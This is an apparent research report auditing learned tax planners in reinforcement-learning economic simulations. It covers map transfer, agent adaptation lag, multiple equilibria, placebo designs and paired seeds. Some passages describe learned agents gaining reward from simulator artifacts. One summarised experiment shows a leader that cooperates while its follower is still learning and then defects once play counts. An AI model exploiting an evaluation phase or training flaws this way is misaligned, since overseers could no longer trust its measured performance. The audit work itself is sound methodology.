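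Neither the journal paper nor the 2021 preprint reports a test of a learned schedule on a map it was not trained on. The supplementary material that the journal paper cites consists of the training algorithm, tables of settings, and a figure relating trade, taxes and welfare.

Other work with a modified AI Economist suggests that the map can strongly affect outcomes. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment that compared materials in isolated bands with materials spread evenly over the map. Under a planner designed to act as an arbitrary ruler, the economy with banded materials ended with powerless agents and no net tax revenue, while the one with evenly spread materials developed distinct social classes and continued to produce revenue. The experiment shows that outcomes depend on the map, but it does not measure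 how well a policy transfers, because it did not move a learned schedule from one map to the other.

### The trial with human players

The closest thing to a transfer test is the 2020 experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Zheng and colleagues applied a schedule learned with simulated agents, without further training, to groups of four people who earned real money. They kept the map but changed much of the game.

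| | Simulated agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Open-Quadrant type, 25 × 25 squares | Same |
| Trading | Allowed | Disabled |
| Actions that cost labour | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only, at a 50% higher cost |
| Episode | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps, lasting five minutes |
| Tax year | 100 steps | 300 steps |
| Learned tax | Network that can change rates each year | One fixed schedule |
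| Bracket cutoffs | Original | Divided by three |

"The AI Economist" calls the fixed tax schedule "Camelback" after its shape, with higher rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins before rescaling. The researchers chose it from several learned policies that had matched or beaten the baselines in simulation. They report that planners with more random choices transferred less well, which suggests that they tried other schedules with people first. If so, the published result may somewhat overstate how well learned schedules transfer.

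Each group was meant to play four episodes, one under each tax policy, in random order. In the first batch, Camelback matched the Saez tax on equality times productivity, did about as well as the US-style tax, and did significantly better than no tax. The 16% lead from the simulation therefore did not reappear with people. In the second batch, Camelback did significantly better than all three alternatives on inverse-income-weighted welfare.

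Zheng and colleagues dropped the 14 of 125 episodes in which total output was below 1,000 coins, often because of connection problems or a player who did not move. Output also depends on the tax, so this rule could have removed some of the worst results of a tax that discouraged work.

The trial is encouraging evidence that a learned schedule can work with different players, though it provides no evidence about other maps. Some human players also used the map in ways the simulated agents had not learned, such as building houses to block off materials or trapping others in corners.

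One explanation for the planner's success in the simulation is that its taxes encourage skilled builders to buy from poorer gatherers. That cannot explain Camelback's success with people, who could not buy anything because trade was disabled. The schedule may simply redistribute effectively when four people have very different earnings.

### What games show about unseen levels

Video games provide stronger evidence about training on a few fixed maps. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, using the same training algorithm as the AI Economist, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Some gap remained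 even with 16,000, and agents did best when every training episode used a new level.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the work to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, and found that closing the gap could take as many as 10,000 levels. In one experiment, agents that played levels in a fixed order during training seemed to progress well, but did badly when the order was random.

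Later projects use much larger collections of tasks. In *Kinetix* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues trained a single agent on tens of millions of generated physics tasks. It could then solve some human-designed tasks it had never seen.

These numbers do not apply directly to tax planners. A planner chooses only seven rates a year, so it may need far fewer maps to learn a general schedule than a game player, which has to react to every obstacle. The simulated agents are more like game players because they navigate using a view of nearby squares. Welfare could therefore fall on a new map because the agents cannot find the wood, even if the tax schedule is sound.

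### Checks on maps, skills and starting places

The most direct check is to test every learned schedule on every map. The five scenarios with ten agents are the best place to start because the population stays the same, and they give 25 combinations of schedule and map for each welfare measure. In each combination, the agents should train on the new map under the transferred rates before anyone measures welfare. With five seeds, this takes 125 rounds of agent training but no new planners. Zheng and colleagues plot the average learned rates for all six scenarios, and their public data deposit is about 20 gigabytes unpacked.

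The made-up results below show how to read such a table. They cover two maps and three planners, the third trained on many maps. Each entry is the gain over a Saez tax tuned for the map in that column.

| Planner trained on | Map A | Map B | New maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Map B | 2% | 11% | 4% |
| Many generated maps | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The planner trained on map A gains 12% there, while the planner trained on map B gains only 2% on map A, so training on map A adds ten points. The planner trained on many maps gains three points less on each of maps A and B than the planner trained on that map, but it gains twice as much as the other two on new maps. Its tax schedule would therefore be the better source of general lessons about taxes.

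The table should also include the US-style schedule, which is the same on every map. Zheng and colleagues found that it often scored higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. If a transferred schedule scores lower than the US-style one on unfamiliar maps, the planner has learned little that applies beyond its own map.

To train on many maps, the experimenter would generate a new layout at each reset and reserve some layouts for testing. Each map should have the same number of wood and stone squares, so that only their positions and the water change. Otherwise some maps would be richer than others. A billion training steps would cover 10,000 maps about 100 times each. The agents also need to train on the varied maps. The experimenter should then compare a planner that observes incomes with one that sets the same rates everywhere. If observing incomes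 helps only when the maps vary, the earlier success of constant rates was partly due to using one map.

Starting positions are easy to vary. Four agents can occupy the four corners in 24 ways, and the 2022 planner trained on only one of them. The learned rates can be tested on all 24 with the same map and skills. A large gain in the original arrangement and small gains in most others would indicate that the rates depend on who starts next to the wood. A separate test should keep the starting corners fixed and draw new skills, because the gain can also come from the gaps between the four skill levels used in training.

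## Planners trained against agents that are still learning

A planner's score also depends on how much its agents have learned. When tax rates change, the agents need many rounds of training to adapt, and until then they act partly as they did under the old rates. A planner that learns during this period collects revenue from a tax before the agents have learned to work less in response. If its lead over a baseline disappears once the agents finish adapting, the lead is an artifact of the training schedule.

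### Revenue collected before behaviour adjusts

In a constructed example, each agent earns one coin per unit of labour, and fully adapted labour equals 1 − τ, where τ is the tax rate. Revenue per agent is τ(1 − τ), which peaks at 0.25 when the rate is 50%. Suppose the agents have settled under a 30% tax, so their labour is 0.7, and the planner now tries another rate. If labour has moved only a fraction a of the way to its new level when the planner measures revenue, the planner sees

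R(τ) = τ × (0.7 + 0.3a − aτ)

and this apparent revenue is highest at

τ = (0.7 + 0.3a) / (2a)

With a = 0.5, the apparent best rate is 85% and the planner records revenue of 0.361, well above the true maximum. Once the agents have adjusted fully, their labour falls to 0.15 and revenue to 0.128, about half of what a 50% tax would raise. If a is below about 0.41, the apparent best rate is 100%, which eventually raises nothing.

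A planner that keeps adjusting its rate makes a smaller error. Labour keeps falling under the high tax, so each new trial starts from a lower level of labour and the apparent best rate falls. If the planner picks the apparent best rate in every round, and the agents close a fraction a of the gap between their current labour and their optimal labour at that rate, the rate settles at 1/(1 + a). The revenue columns in the table show how much each rate raises once the agents have fully adjusted.

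| Fraction of the adjustment completed (a) | First apparent best rate | Revenue | Rate the planner settles at | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54% | 0.248 | 53% | 0.249 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 0.228 | 59% | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.128 | 67% | 0.222 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0 | 77% | 0.178 |

The remaining error is hard to detect. With a = 0.5, the planner settles at a rate of 67%, and the agents have fully adjusted to it by then, so training them further would change nothing. The planner stays there because it underestimates the revenue from every lower rate. If it tries 50%, labour at first rises only halfway, from 0.33 to 0.42, and revenue drops from 0.222 to 0.208. Revenue would rise to 0.25 if the planner waited for the agents to adjust fully.

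In Gather-Trade-Build, the agents observe the current tax rates, so their network can respond to a new rate immediately if it has learned how. The response lags when the network has had too little training on that rate. Early in training, it has had few examples of any rate. Later, as the planner settles on a narrow range of rates, the network gets little further training on the others, so the agents' response to a large change may be incomplete.

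### The AI Economist's safeguards

Zheng and colleagues use several safeguards to keep badly adapted agents from disrupting the planner's training. They first train the agents for 50 million steps without taxes. The penalty for labour starts low and rises during this phase. Most actions require labour and few earn coins, so agents that faced the full penalty from the start could learn to do nothing.

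The second phase adds taxes and lasts another billion steps. A cap on the marginal rates starts low and gradually rises. Without the cap, a planner that was still choosing rates at random could take nearly all of an agent's income, and the agent would have no reason to get better at earning it.

The planner's rates are deliberately random at the beginning of this phase. The planner's bonus for partly random choices, called an entropy bonus, is large at first. The entropy of a policy π is

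entropy(π) = −E[log π]

For a single bracket, entropy is about 3.1 if the planner picks all 22 options (21 rates or no change) equally often and zero if it always picks the same one. When the entropy bonus is large, the planner does best by choosing almost at random, so the agents practise under a wide range of taxes. As the researchers reduce the bonus, welfare counts for more in the planner's objective. The planner begins to improve its schedule about 30 million steps into the second phase. The agents also receive an entropy bonus to keep them exploring.

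In each round of training, the algorithm also updates the agents' network 40 times and the planner's network 4 times. A round runs 30 copies of the simulation for 200 steps each, which gives the planner only 60 tax decisions to learn from.

Zheng and colleagues found that the planner fails to improve welfare if they reduce its entropy bonus too quickly and it starts learning too early. One cause they give is that poorly adapted agents distort the planner's reward. Even with all the safeguards, welfare falls while taxes are phased in and fluctuates widely early in training. The agents' lag in adapting can therefore mislead a planner in this simulation badly enough to stop it learning. A smaller lag might let training succeed but push the final tax rates too high, and this experiment would not reveal that.

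### What the final averages leave untested

The welfare figures in the 2022 paper are averages over the last 3,000 training episodes, 100 from each copy of the simulation. Those episodes cover 3 million steps, or 0.3% of the second phase. Averaging reduces random variation between episodes, but it cannot correct for lag, because the agents are at almost the same stage of learning in every episode.

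Lag could also make the comparison with the baselines unfair. The US-style rates never change, so the agents have a billion steps to adapt to a single schedule, whereas they have to keep adjusting to the learned planner's rates, which change as it trains. The Saez tax falls in between, because its rates follow the agents' recent incomes. Lag would therefore affect the planner's score more than the baselines' scores. The paper does not report a test that freezes the finished planner and trains the agents further.

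Zheng and colleagues compared the four-agent economy after 250 million steps with the same economy after a billion. Over that period, the planner raised its tax rates on incomes below 9 coins and on those between 39 and 160 coins. The distribution of pre-tax incomes changed little, but post-tax incomes became more equal.

Agents that adapt slowly would produce this pattern, since they would keep working as they had under the lower rates. Agents that had adapted but had little reason to change, such as those that always earn more than 160 coins, would produce it too. The second explanation seems more likely, because 750 million steps is a long time to adjust, but only further training under fixed rates could confirm it.

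### A best-response test with 100 consumers

Curry and colleagues ran such a test in their economy of consumers, firms and a government. They trained the agents in stages. The consumers learned first, under fixed prices and wages. The firms' prices and wages then varied at random over a widening range, so that the consumers could adapt before the firms began to learn. They repeated the procedure with the government's taxes. Without these stages, training collapsed much more often into an economy with almost no activity.

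The test measures how close the result is to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by doing so. Curry and colleagues further trained one type of player at a time, such as all the consumers, while keeping the other types' policies fixed. The table shows each type's improvement as a percentage of the reward it had gained during the original training.

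| Type trained further | Largest improvement across ten seeds | Improvement apart from a few anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | under 3% | under 0.2% |
| Firms | under 10% | under 5% |
| Government | under 1% | under 0.1% |

When they ran the same test halfway through training, the improvements were much larger. This control shows that the test can detect players who have not finished adapting.

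The measured values are lower bounds on ε because the extra training is itself reinforcement learning and can miss a better strategy. In some of the consumer tests, utility went down.

The test also treats all the consumers as a single player, because they share one network and change their behaviour together. A single consumer might gain from a change that would not help the group. For example, when a product is scarce in this model, consumers receive shares in proportion to their orders. One consumer with spare money could get more by ordering more, but nobody's share would grow if everyone did so.

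The government can have a small ε without having found the best tax, because consumers and firms can react to new rates during its test only as far as they have already learned to. In the constructed example, the planner that settled at 67% would pass, since lower rates appear to raise less revenue. Its agents would pass too, because they have fully adapted to 67%. The economy would then be in equilibrium with a tax rate 17 points too high.

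### Different equilibria, different gains

Fully adapted agents can still settle into more than one pattern of behaviour. For example, firms might pay high wages and sell to well-paid consumers, or pay low wages to people who work and buy little. Each pattern can be stable because no single agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

In the versions with an export market, Curry and colleagues found stable outcomes that differed clearly in prices, wages and hours worked. Without exports, most runs ended with very low wages and little production, but one reached much higher welfare.

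Social welfare under the learned government ranged from 3,000 to 4,000 depending on the outcome, compared with 3,160 under the best fixed tax rates. The learned government did anywhere from 5% worse to 27% better. Curry and colleagues report a best-case improvement of almost 15%, which does not match the 27% implied by the top of their range.

A hypothetical example shows how this can distort a comparison. In each run, an economy is equally likely to settle at high or low employment. The planner's tax scores 105 at high employment and 55 at low, and the baseline scores 100 and 50, so the planner's true advantage is 5 points in either case. If the experimenter averages three runs of each policy, the measured gain has a standard deviation of about 20 points. Reducing that to 2.5 would take 200 runs of each policy. Comparing the policies separately at high and low employment would show the 5-point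 difference straight away.

Real economies may also have several stable outcomes, so a tax that reliably moves people from a bad one to a better one would be a policy insight. In the simulation, however, the outcome the agents reach depends partly on the networks' starting weights and the order of training. Neither has a counterpart in a real economy, so a gain that appears only with certain starting weights or one training order is an artifact.

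This risk looks smaller in the AI Economist, where planners trained with different random seeds learned similar tax schedules. But every run used the same curriculum, and Curry and colleagues caution that a curriculum may favour some equilibria over others.

### Short tax years and missed gains

The language-model workers in *LLM Economist* also need time to adjust. After the planner changes the tax brackets, their average utility at first rises by more than 2,000 units per step as they find better working hours. Within 120 steps, slightly less than the standard 128-step tax year, these gains shrink to the level of random variation.

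The researchers also tried other lengths and compared the welfare the planner achieved with their estimate of the best possible. The number of tax years in the table is calculated from the other two columns.

| Steps in a tax year | Total steps | Tax years | Welfare as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
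| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The paper's text reports that the shortest years, with 5 or 10 steps, stayed below 65% of the optimum, although the detailed results are for 8 and 16 steps. Either way, planners that changed taxes before workers had adjusted did worse. Lag can therefore hide real gains as well as produce false ones. A good schedule may score badly in its first few steps, and a planner that evaluates it too soon will abandon it.

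The experiment does not isolate the effect of the year's length, because the runs with short years were also much shorter overall. The planners in those runs made about as many decisions as the others, but the workers had only 310 or 600 steps to learn. Running every version for 6,000 steps would show how much of the shortfall comes from changing taxes too often.

### Why instant responses can also fail

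Making agents respond perfectly and at once does not always solve the problem of slow agents misleading a planner. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) prove this in *Oracles & Followers* by constructing a game in which the follower always switches immediately to its best response, yet two standard learning methods, tabular Q-learning and policy gradient, cannot find the leader's best policy.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher reward in any single round, but both players do better if they always cooperate. A leader can secure cooperation by committing to tit-for-tat, which means copying the follower's previous move. A follower that responds perfectly then never defects. The leader therefore gets no experience of retaliating, so its training algorithm cannot learn that the threat of retaliation keeps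 the follower cooperating. In the game built for the proof, the leader's few chance encounters with defection push its policy away from the best one.

A tax planner would face this difficulty if it threatened to raise next year's rates whenever agents held back income this year. Agents who responded perfectly would never hold income back, so the planner would never learn the value of the threat. The problem is probably minor in Gather-Trade-Build. Agents there see each year's rates before they act, so much of their response happens within the episode. Gasztowtt and colleagues also found that the best rates can be static, which leaves little need for threats.

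Gerstgrasser and Parkes also set out two conditions under which the leader's highest-scoring policy is its best one. The followers must reach their best response to each policy the leader considers, and the leader must be scored only against that response. They say the AI Economist does not train its agents to convergence and also appears to reward the planner while those agents are still learning. Its method is therefore not guaranteed to find the best tax, though it may still find a good one.

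In one of Gerstgrasser and Parkes's experiments, on a small game, the method broke these conditions by giving the leader rewards while the follower was still learning, and the leader failed to find the game's only Stackelberg equilibrium. They explain that counting rewards during learning favours policies to which the follower quickly learns its response, even if they bring the leader only a medium reward. Another policy may bring a high reward, but only after the follower has learned a more difficult response.

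In another experiment, the leader received a single extra input that showed whether the follower was still learning its response or had begun to play for real. The leader learned to play tit-for-tat in the first stage, which persuaded the follower to cooperate, and then to defect throughout the second. This earned it a higher reward than an honest commitment would have. The result is direct evidence that a learned leader can exploit a follower that stops adapting too soon. Gerstgrasser and Parkes note that a network with memory could work out the stage without the extra input. The AI Economist's planner has such a memory, so if a separate adaptation stage is added to that system, the planner should not be able to recognise it.

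### Putting the agents' learning inside the planner's problem

Gerstgrasser and Parkes solve the problem of instant responses by including the followers' adaptation in the leader's training episodes. Each episode has two parts. In the first, the followers learn by observing what the leader does in different situations, and the leader receives no reward. In the second, the followers have finished adapting, the game proceeds as usual, and the leader is rewarded. The training algorithm can then connect the leader's actions in the first part with the followers' behavior in the second.

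*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) extends this work. It treats the followers and their learning procedure as part of the environment in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem for a single learner that sees only part of its environment. The researchers prove that an optimal policy in this combined problem is also the leader's best commitment in the original game.

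The proof assumes that the leader reacts to a given history of the game in the same way in both parts of the episode, which rules out the trick with tit-for-tat. It also assumes that the followers can learn about the leader's policy only by observing its choices, without access to its network weights, and that they start learning from scratch in each evaluation. The result concerns the optimal policy, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not claim that training will always find it.

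The followers do not have to reach an equilibrium. Their learning procedure can stop after a fixed number of rounds, but the guarantee then covers only followers who learn in exactly that way. If the procedure is a poor model of taxpayers, a tax that is optimal for the simulated followers may not be optimal for real people. In the constructed example, if followers always started out adapted to a 30% tax and stopped halfway to their best response to the new tax, the optimal tax would be 85%.

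Slow adjustment can be realistic, since people take time to change jobs or working hours and a real government collects revenue in the meantime. Gerstgrasser and colleagues accept that a leader may reasonably value what happens during adaptation, for instance when it deals with human participants. But learning rates and the number of training updates determine how fast simulated agents adjust, and that speed has no connection with how quickly people respond to a tax. To study a real transition, a modeller would need to build a realistic delay into the simulated economy and fully train the agents in that economy.

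Retraining followers for every new policy takes a lot of computation. Gerstgrasser and Parkes reduce it by first training one follower against many random leaders, giving it a description of the leader's policy as an extra input. In repeated two-player games, this method needed about 50,000 steps to reach rewards similar to those reported for an earlier method after 1.28 billion. They describe the AI Economist's curriculum as a rudimentary version of the same idea. If the planner used fixed rates, the description could be the list of rates, which the agents in Gather-Trade-Build already observe.

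### Checks on agents' adaptation

The most direct check is to freeze the planner, train only the agents, and plot welfare against extra training. The experimenter should do the same for every baseline. A single measurement is not enough, as the constructed example shows. Its agents start from a 30% tax and close half of the remaining gap in each round.

| Rounds of agent training after the change | Revenue at 85% | Revenue at 50% |
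|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.256 |
| Full adjustment | 0.128 | 0.250 |

The higher tax does better than the lower one after one round but worse after two. Measuring the AI Economist's gain after 10, 30, 100 and 300 million extra steps would show whether the gain is still changing.

A flat curve shows that the agents have adapted to the planner's rates, but those rates may still be wrong, as with the planner that settled at 67%. To detect this, the experimenter can raise and lower each bracket's rate by 10 points, train the agents fully under each new schedule, and compare welfare. With seven brackets, this takes up to 14 rounds of agent training for each seed. If welfare improves under one of these schedules, the planner had not found the best rates, and its reported gain may be too small.

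The experimenter can discard the trained agents and train new ones under the frozen tax, starting from different random weights. The new agents should still begin with low labour costs and low taxes, since otherwise they may learn to do nothing. If their welfare scores fall into separate groups, the economy probably has several equilibria, and the experimenter should compare the planner and the baseline within each group. It also helps to swap the agents, so that those trained under the Saez tax adapt to the learned tax and vice versa. If the outcome under a given tax depends on which tax the agents were first trained under, part of the measured gain comes from that earlier training.

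A search for profitable deviations should test one agent at a time. In the AI Economist, all agents share a network, so the experimenter would give one agent its own copy and train only that copy while everyone else stays fixed. Testing four agents with ten seeds each would require 40 runs. The results should report the change in social welfare as well as the agent's own gain in utility, because a small change by the best builder could greatly affect the others.

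To check that the search works, the experimenter can repeat it with agents saved from early in training, which should have plenty of room to improve. Hand-written strategies provide another check. For example, an agent that alternates between years of high and low income might do better than the learned behaviour under a schedule with falling rates.

Random exploration by the agents can make taxes look less harmful than they are. Suppose a fifth of labour is random and averages 0.5 whatever the tax, while the rest equals 1 − τ, where τ is the tax rate. Revenue then peaks at a rate of 56% instead of 50%, because the random labour continues however high the tax is. The planner's own random exploration tends to lower its revenue. If it switches at random between 30% and 70%, and the agents adapt fully to each rate, it raises 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 at a steady 50%.

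The experimenter should therefore remove the two sources of randomness separately. The planner should always use its most likely rates. For the agents, it is safer to reduce the entropy bonus gradually while training continues, because agents that always take their most likely action could get stuck, for instance by blocking each other in a narrow passage.

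## Tests that separate an artifact from a policy insight

After changing any simulation setting, an experimenter can test the original policy as it is (a frozen test) or train a new planner under the changed setting (a retrained test). Either test can mislead on its own. In a frozen test, the gain may vanish only because the policy was not trained under the new conditions. In a retrained test, the gain may survive because the new planner exploits a different weakness in the simulator. Running both tests distinguishes four cases, since the gain can survive or vanish in each.

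| Frozen gain | Retrained gain | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | The gain does not depend on this setting | Look for the economic mechanism behind it |
| Disappears | Survives | The original policy fitted its own setting | Compare the old and new policies |
| Survives | Disappears | The new training run failed | Train for longer, or start from the old policy |
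| Disappears | Disappears | The gain was an artifact | Check that a tax can still help in the changed economy |

The third case points to a training failure because the new planner could have chosen the old policy. If the old tax schedule still beats the baselines in the changed economy, a new planner that does worse than that schedule has searched badly. This reasoning holds only if both tests use the same baselines. Otherwise, the retrained planner's gain may disappear because the experimenter improved the baseline.

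The six scenarios in the 2022 paper are in effect retrained tests of the map and the population. Without matching frozen tests, we can't tell whether the learned schedules belong in the first or second row of the table.

Most gains will shrink rather than vanish, so the experimenter should decide in advance how much of a gain must remain to pass the test. One possible rule is that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above half the original gain. If the original gain was 12% and the new interval runs from 1% to 9%, the interval includes the 6% threshold, so the test is inconclusive and needs more seeds.

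### Retuned baselines and changed economies

Both tests need baselines tuned to the changed economy. In a constructed example, the learned policy scores 106 after the change, while the Saez tax scores 95 with its old elasticity and 104 with one found by a new search. The learned policy's gain falls from about 12% to about 2% when the baseline is retuned, so most of the original gain came from the baseline's outdated elasticity.

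The planner also gets a much larger search, adjusting seven rates over a billion steps, while the experimenter tunes a single number for the Saez tax. A tougher baseline would be the best fixed set of seven rates that a simple search can find in the same simulation.

Changing a setting can also change how much any tax can achieve. Suppose the free market, the Saez tax and the learned policy score 80, 100 and 112 in the original economy, and 96, 100 and 103 on a map with more wood. The learned policy's lead over the Saez tax falls from 12 points to 3, but the Saez tax's lead over the free market also falls, from 20 points to 4. As a share of the Saez tax's lead, the learned policy's lead grows from 60% to 75%, so the drop in points doesn't by itself show that the lead was an artifact.

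Experimenters should therefore report free-market welfare, incomes and trade alongside the gain. Where possible, they should choose changes that leave average income the same.

### Tests with a known answer

An experimenter can check a planner's training method in an economy where theory already gives the best policy. Zheng and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a one-step economy, where their planner matched the Saez tax over five seeds. The result is good evidence that the optimiser works on simple problems.

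The same simplicity keeps most artifacts from appearing, because the economy has no map, later period or second tax year. It also hides the effects of having few agents, since each of the 100 agents gets back only 1% of its own tax and no agent's work affects another's best choice.

Some economies that last many steps also have known answers. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains a single household in a business-cycle model that can be solved by hand because capital wears out completely each period. The household learned the correct answer, which is to spend about 66% of its wealth at every step under the published parameters.

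This answer assumes that the economy never ends, so the model can also reveal end-of-episode effects. In the standard solution for a fixed end date, a household that knows when the episode will stop spends 69% on the third-to-last step, 75% on the next, and everything on the last. A rise in spending at the end would therefore show that the household had learned the time limit. The model has no tax planner, so it tests only the agents' behavior.

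Matching the best score does not guarantee that a learner has found the best policy. In a similar model, Rawat compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms with a near-exact numerical solution, using the same 30 starting points and sequences of shocks for each. One of them, DDPG, came within 2% of the best return, but its consumption typically differed from the correct amount by about 0.19, compared with a normal level of 1.26. Known-answer tests should therefore compare tax rates as well as welfare.

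### A placebo economy

A placebo economy is one in which, in theory, no tax can help. The following design is a proposal constructed for this report. Each agent in Gather-Trade-Build gets a fenced plot with its own wood and stone, and trading is turned off. Setting η to zero makes each agent's utility rise in direct proportion to its coins, and social welfare is the unweighted average of the agents' utilities.

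The planner's score is then average coins minus average labour. Taxes only move coins between agents, so they can change the score only by changing what the agents do. Without taxes, each agent maximises its own coins minus labour, and its choices affect nobody else, so no tax schedule can do better than the free market. The Saez formula gives the same result, because equal welfare weights make G equal to 1 at every income, which makes the tax rate zero.

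A planner trained in this economy should learn rates that leave the agents' behaviour unchanged. If it appears to beat the free market, the possible causes are chance, an error in the code, or agents that have not learned to maximise their own utility. Repeating the training with ten random seeds would show how large a gain can arise by chance. The planner's score must discount the future as the agents do; otherwise a tax could raise the score by offsetting their impatience.

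This placebo cannot detect a reward for taxing just before the reset, because the agents' and the planner's horizons end at the same step. It can be adapted to detect the effects of a small population if the experimenter keeps the private plots but reopens the market. With many competing traders, standard theory again implies that no tax can raise the score, but four agents may hold out for better prices and fail to make worthwhile trades. A gain that appears with four agents and shrinks towards zero as the experimenter adds copies of the agents and their plots to the same market would come from having so few traders.

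### Removing the planner's observations

Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced every input to the AI Economist's planner in Gather-Trade-Build with the number 1, and the planner performed as well as before over three seeds. They kept the original network and input size to avoid searching for a new learning rate.

MetaGrad trains a planner by calculating how its incentives change what the agents learn. A similar experiment on this method removed the network entirely and trained the incentives directly as a short list of numbers. Performance again did not suffer over ten seeds in a small game called Escape Room.

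The Gather-Trade-Build result is evidence against artifacts that depend on economic data, such as recognising the last tax year from the number of coins agents hold. Fixed tax rates may still be fitted to the simulation's map, bracket cutoffs, four skill levels or fixed ending.

Three seeds per version can rule out only a large effect. If welfare varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval from three runs of each version extends about 4.5 points on either side of the measured difference.

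The planner may also have failed to learn to use valuable information. In three other environments, Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the AI Economist's method gained nothing from observations, while an older language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, chose better policies when it received a summary of past episodes. The language model used the information differently, to pick its next policy, but its improvement shows that the data had some value. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about what this planner learned than about whether the best tax rates are static.

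### Could the planner still count time steps?

A network with a memory can keep time even if its inputs never change. At each step, a recurrent network computes a new internal state from its previous state and its current input. With every input set to one, this becomes

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, 1)

If the memory starts each episode at the same value, it passes through the same sequence of states every time. Its state at the start of year 10 can differ from its state at the start of year 1, so the network can set different taxes in each year. Zheng and colleagues' planner sets taxes only once a year but receives an input at every step, so its memory updates 100 times between decisions.

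The design therefore allows the planner to raise taxes just before the reset without seeing any economic data. The published results do not show whether it does. The planner could not do this in the three other environments, where it had no memory and acted once per episode.

A direct test would replace the network with trainable tax rates, as in the MetaGrad experiment. One version would use the same seven rates for the whole episode, and another would use 70, seven for each tax year. If both versions reach the same welfare, varying the rates by year provides no benefit. If the 70-rate version does better mainly because of its rates in year 10, the final year, the advantage comes from the end of the episode.

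### A simpler planner as a competitor

Gasztowtt and colleagues also compared the AI Economist's method with bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly from a fixed list of options and record the average payoff of each. The simplest, called epsilon-greedy, has no neural network. It usually picks the option with the highest average and occasionally tries one at random.

The comparison used three environments. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, and the planner sets three tax rates. In Clean Up, the planner pays seven agents to harvest apples, clean a polluted river or do something else. In Contextual Escape Room, some of the five agents must give up reward at a lever to open a door for the others.

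Harvest illustrates the small-population problem. Because tax revenue is shared among seven agents, an agent taxed at 100% would still keep a seventh of each apple. The researchers therefore multiplied all taxes by four so that overharvesting could leave an agent worse off.

The table shows the average final payoff over ten seeds with its standard error, and the number of steps each method needed to settle. The step counts leave out the time the agents spent adapting.

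| | Harvest | Clean Up | Contextual Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff, AI Economist's method | 44.7 ± 0.7 | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 23.5 ± 0.5 |
| Payoff, epsilon-greedy | 44.0 ± 0.4 | 38.2 ± 1.1 | 24.0 ± 0.2 |
| Steps, AI Economist's method | 984,000 | 2,465,000 | 5,050 |
| Steps, epsilon-greedy | 587,000 | 2,003,000 | 4,840 |

The bandit roughly matched the neural planner's payoff in Harvest and Contextual Escape Room, and converged faster on average in all three environments. The neural planner earned a clearly higher payoff in Clean Up, where agents behave sensibly only when the payment for other actions is close to zero. The neural planner could lower that payment separately, while the bandit had to find a good combination of all three payments.

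These results show that a high score in such environments does not require a sophisticated policy. They are weaker evidence about artifacts, because a bandit searches the same simulator for the same reward and can exploit the same flaws. In an audit, a bandit is useful as a baseline, though in Gather-Trade-Build it would have to adjust one bracket at a time because there are so many possible tax schedules.

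### Paired random seeds

Every audit compares policies that vary from one training run to the next. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it determines things like the agents' initial network weights and the shocks they face. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured how much precision an experimenter gains by running both policies on the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed.

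The experiment used TaxAI, a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns to tax them. Only one of the two versions of the government could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions on 22 seeds, 44 runs in all, under each of three objectives: high output, low inequality, or both.

With n seeds, pairing changes the variance of the estimated difference by

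Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) × Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of the two policies on the same seed. If a seed that is good for one policy is usually good for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate becomes more precise. Across the three objectives, the correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for output and from 0.68 to 0.96 for the Gini index of wealth.

The table shows the estimated effects of basic income when the government pursued both objectives.

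| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of wealth | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Output per person (× 100,000) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Tax as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

The paired and independent intervals have the same estimated effects and differ only in how they treat the variation. For wealth inequality, the independent interval is 4.6 times as wide as the paired one, so an experimenter using independent seeds would need about 21 times as many runs, or more than 900, to match the precision of the 44 paired runs.

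Sharma suggests that each seed steers the economy towards one of a few fiscal regimes and that basic income changes the outcome only slightly within that regime. The output results support this, since adding basic income on a given seed typically changed output by 6% to 15% of the variation between seeds. Wealth inequality changed by a larger share, 53% to 67% of the variation between seeds.

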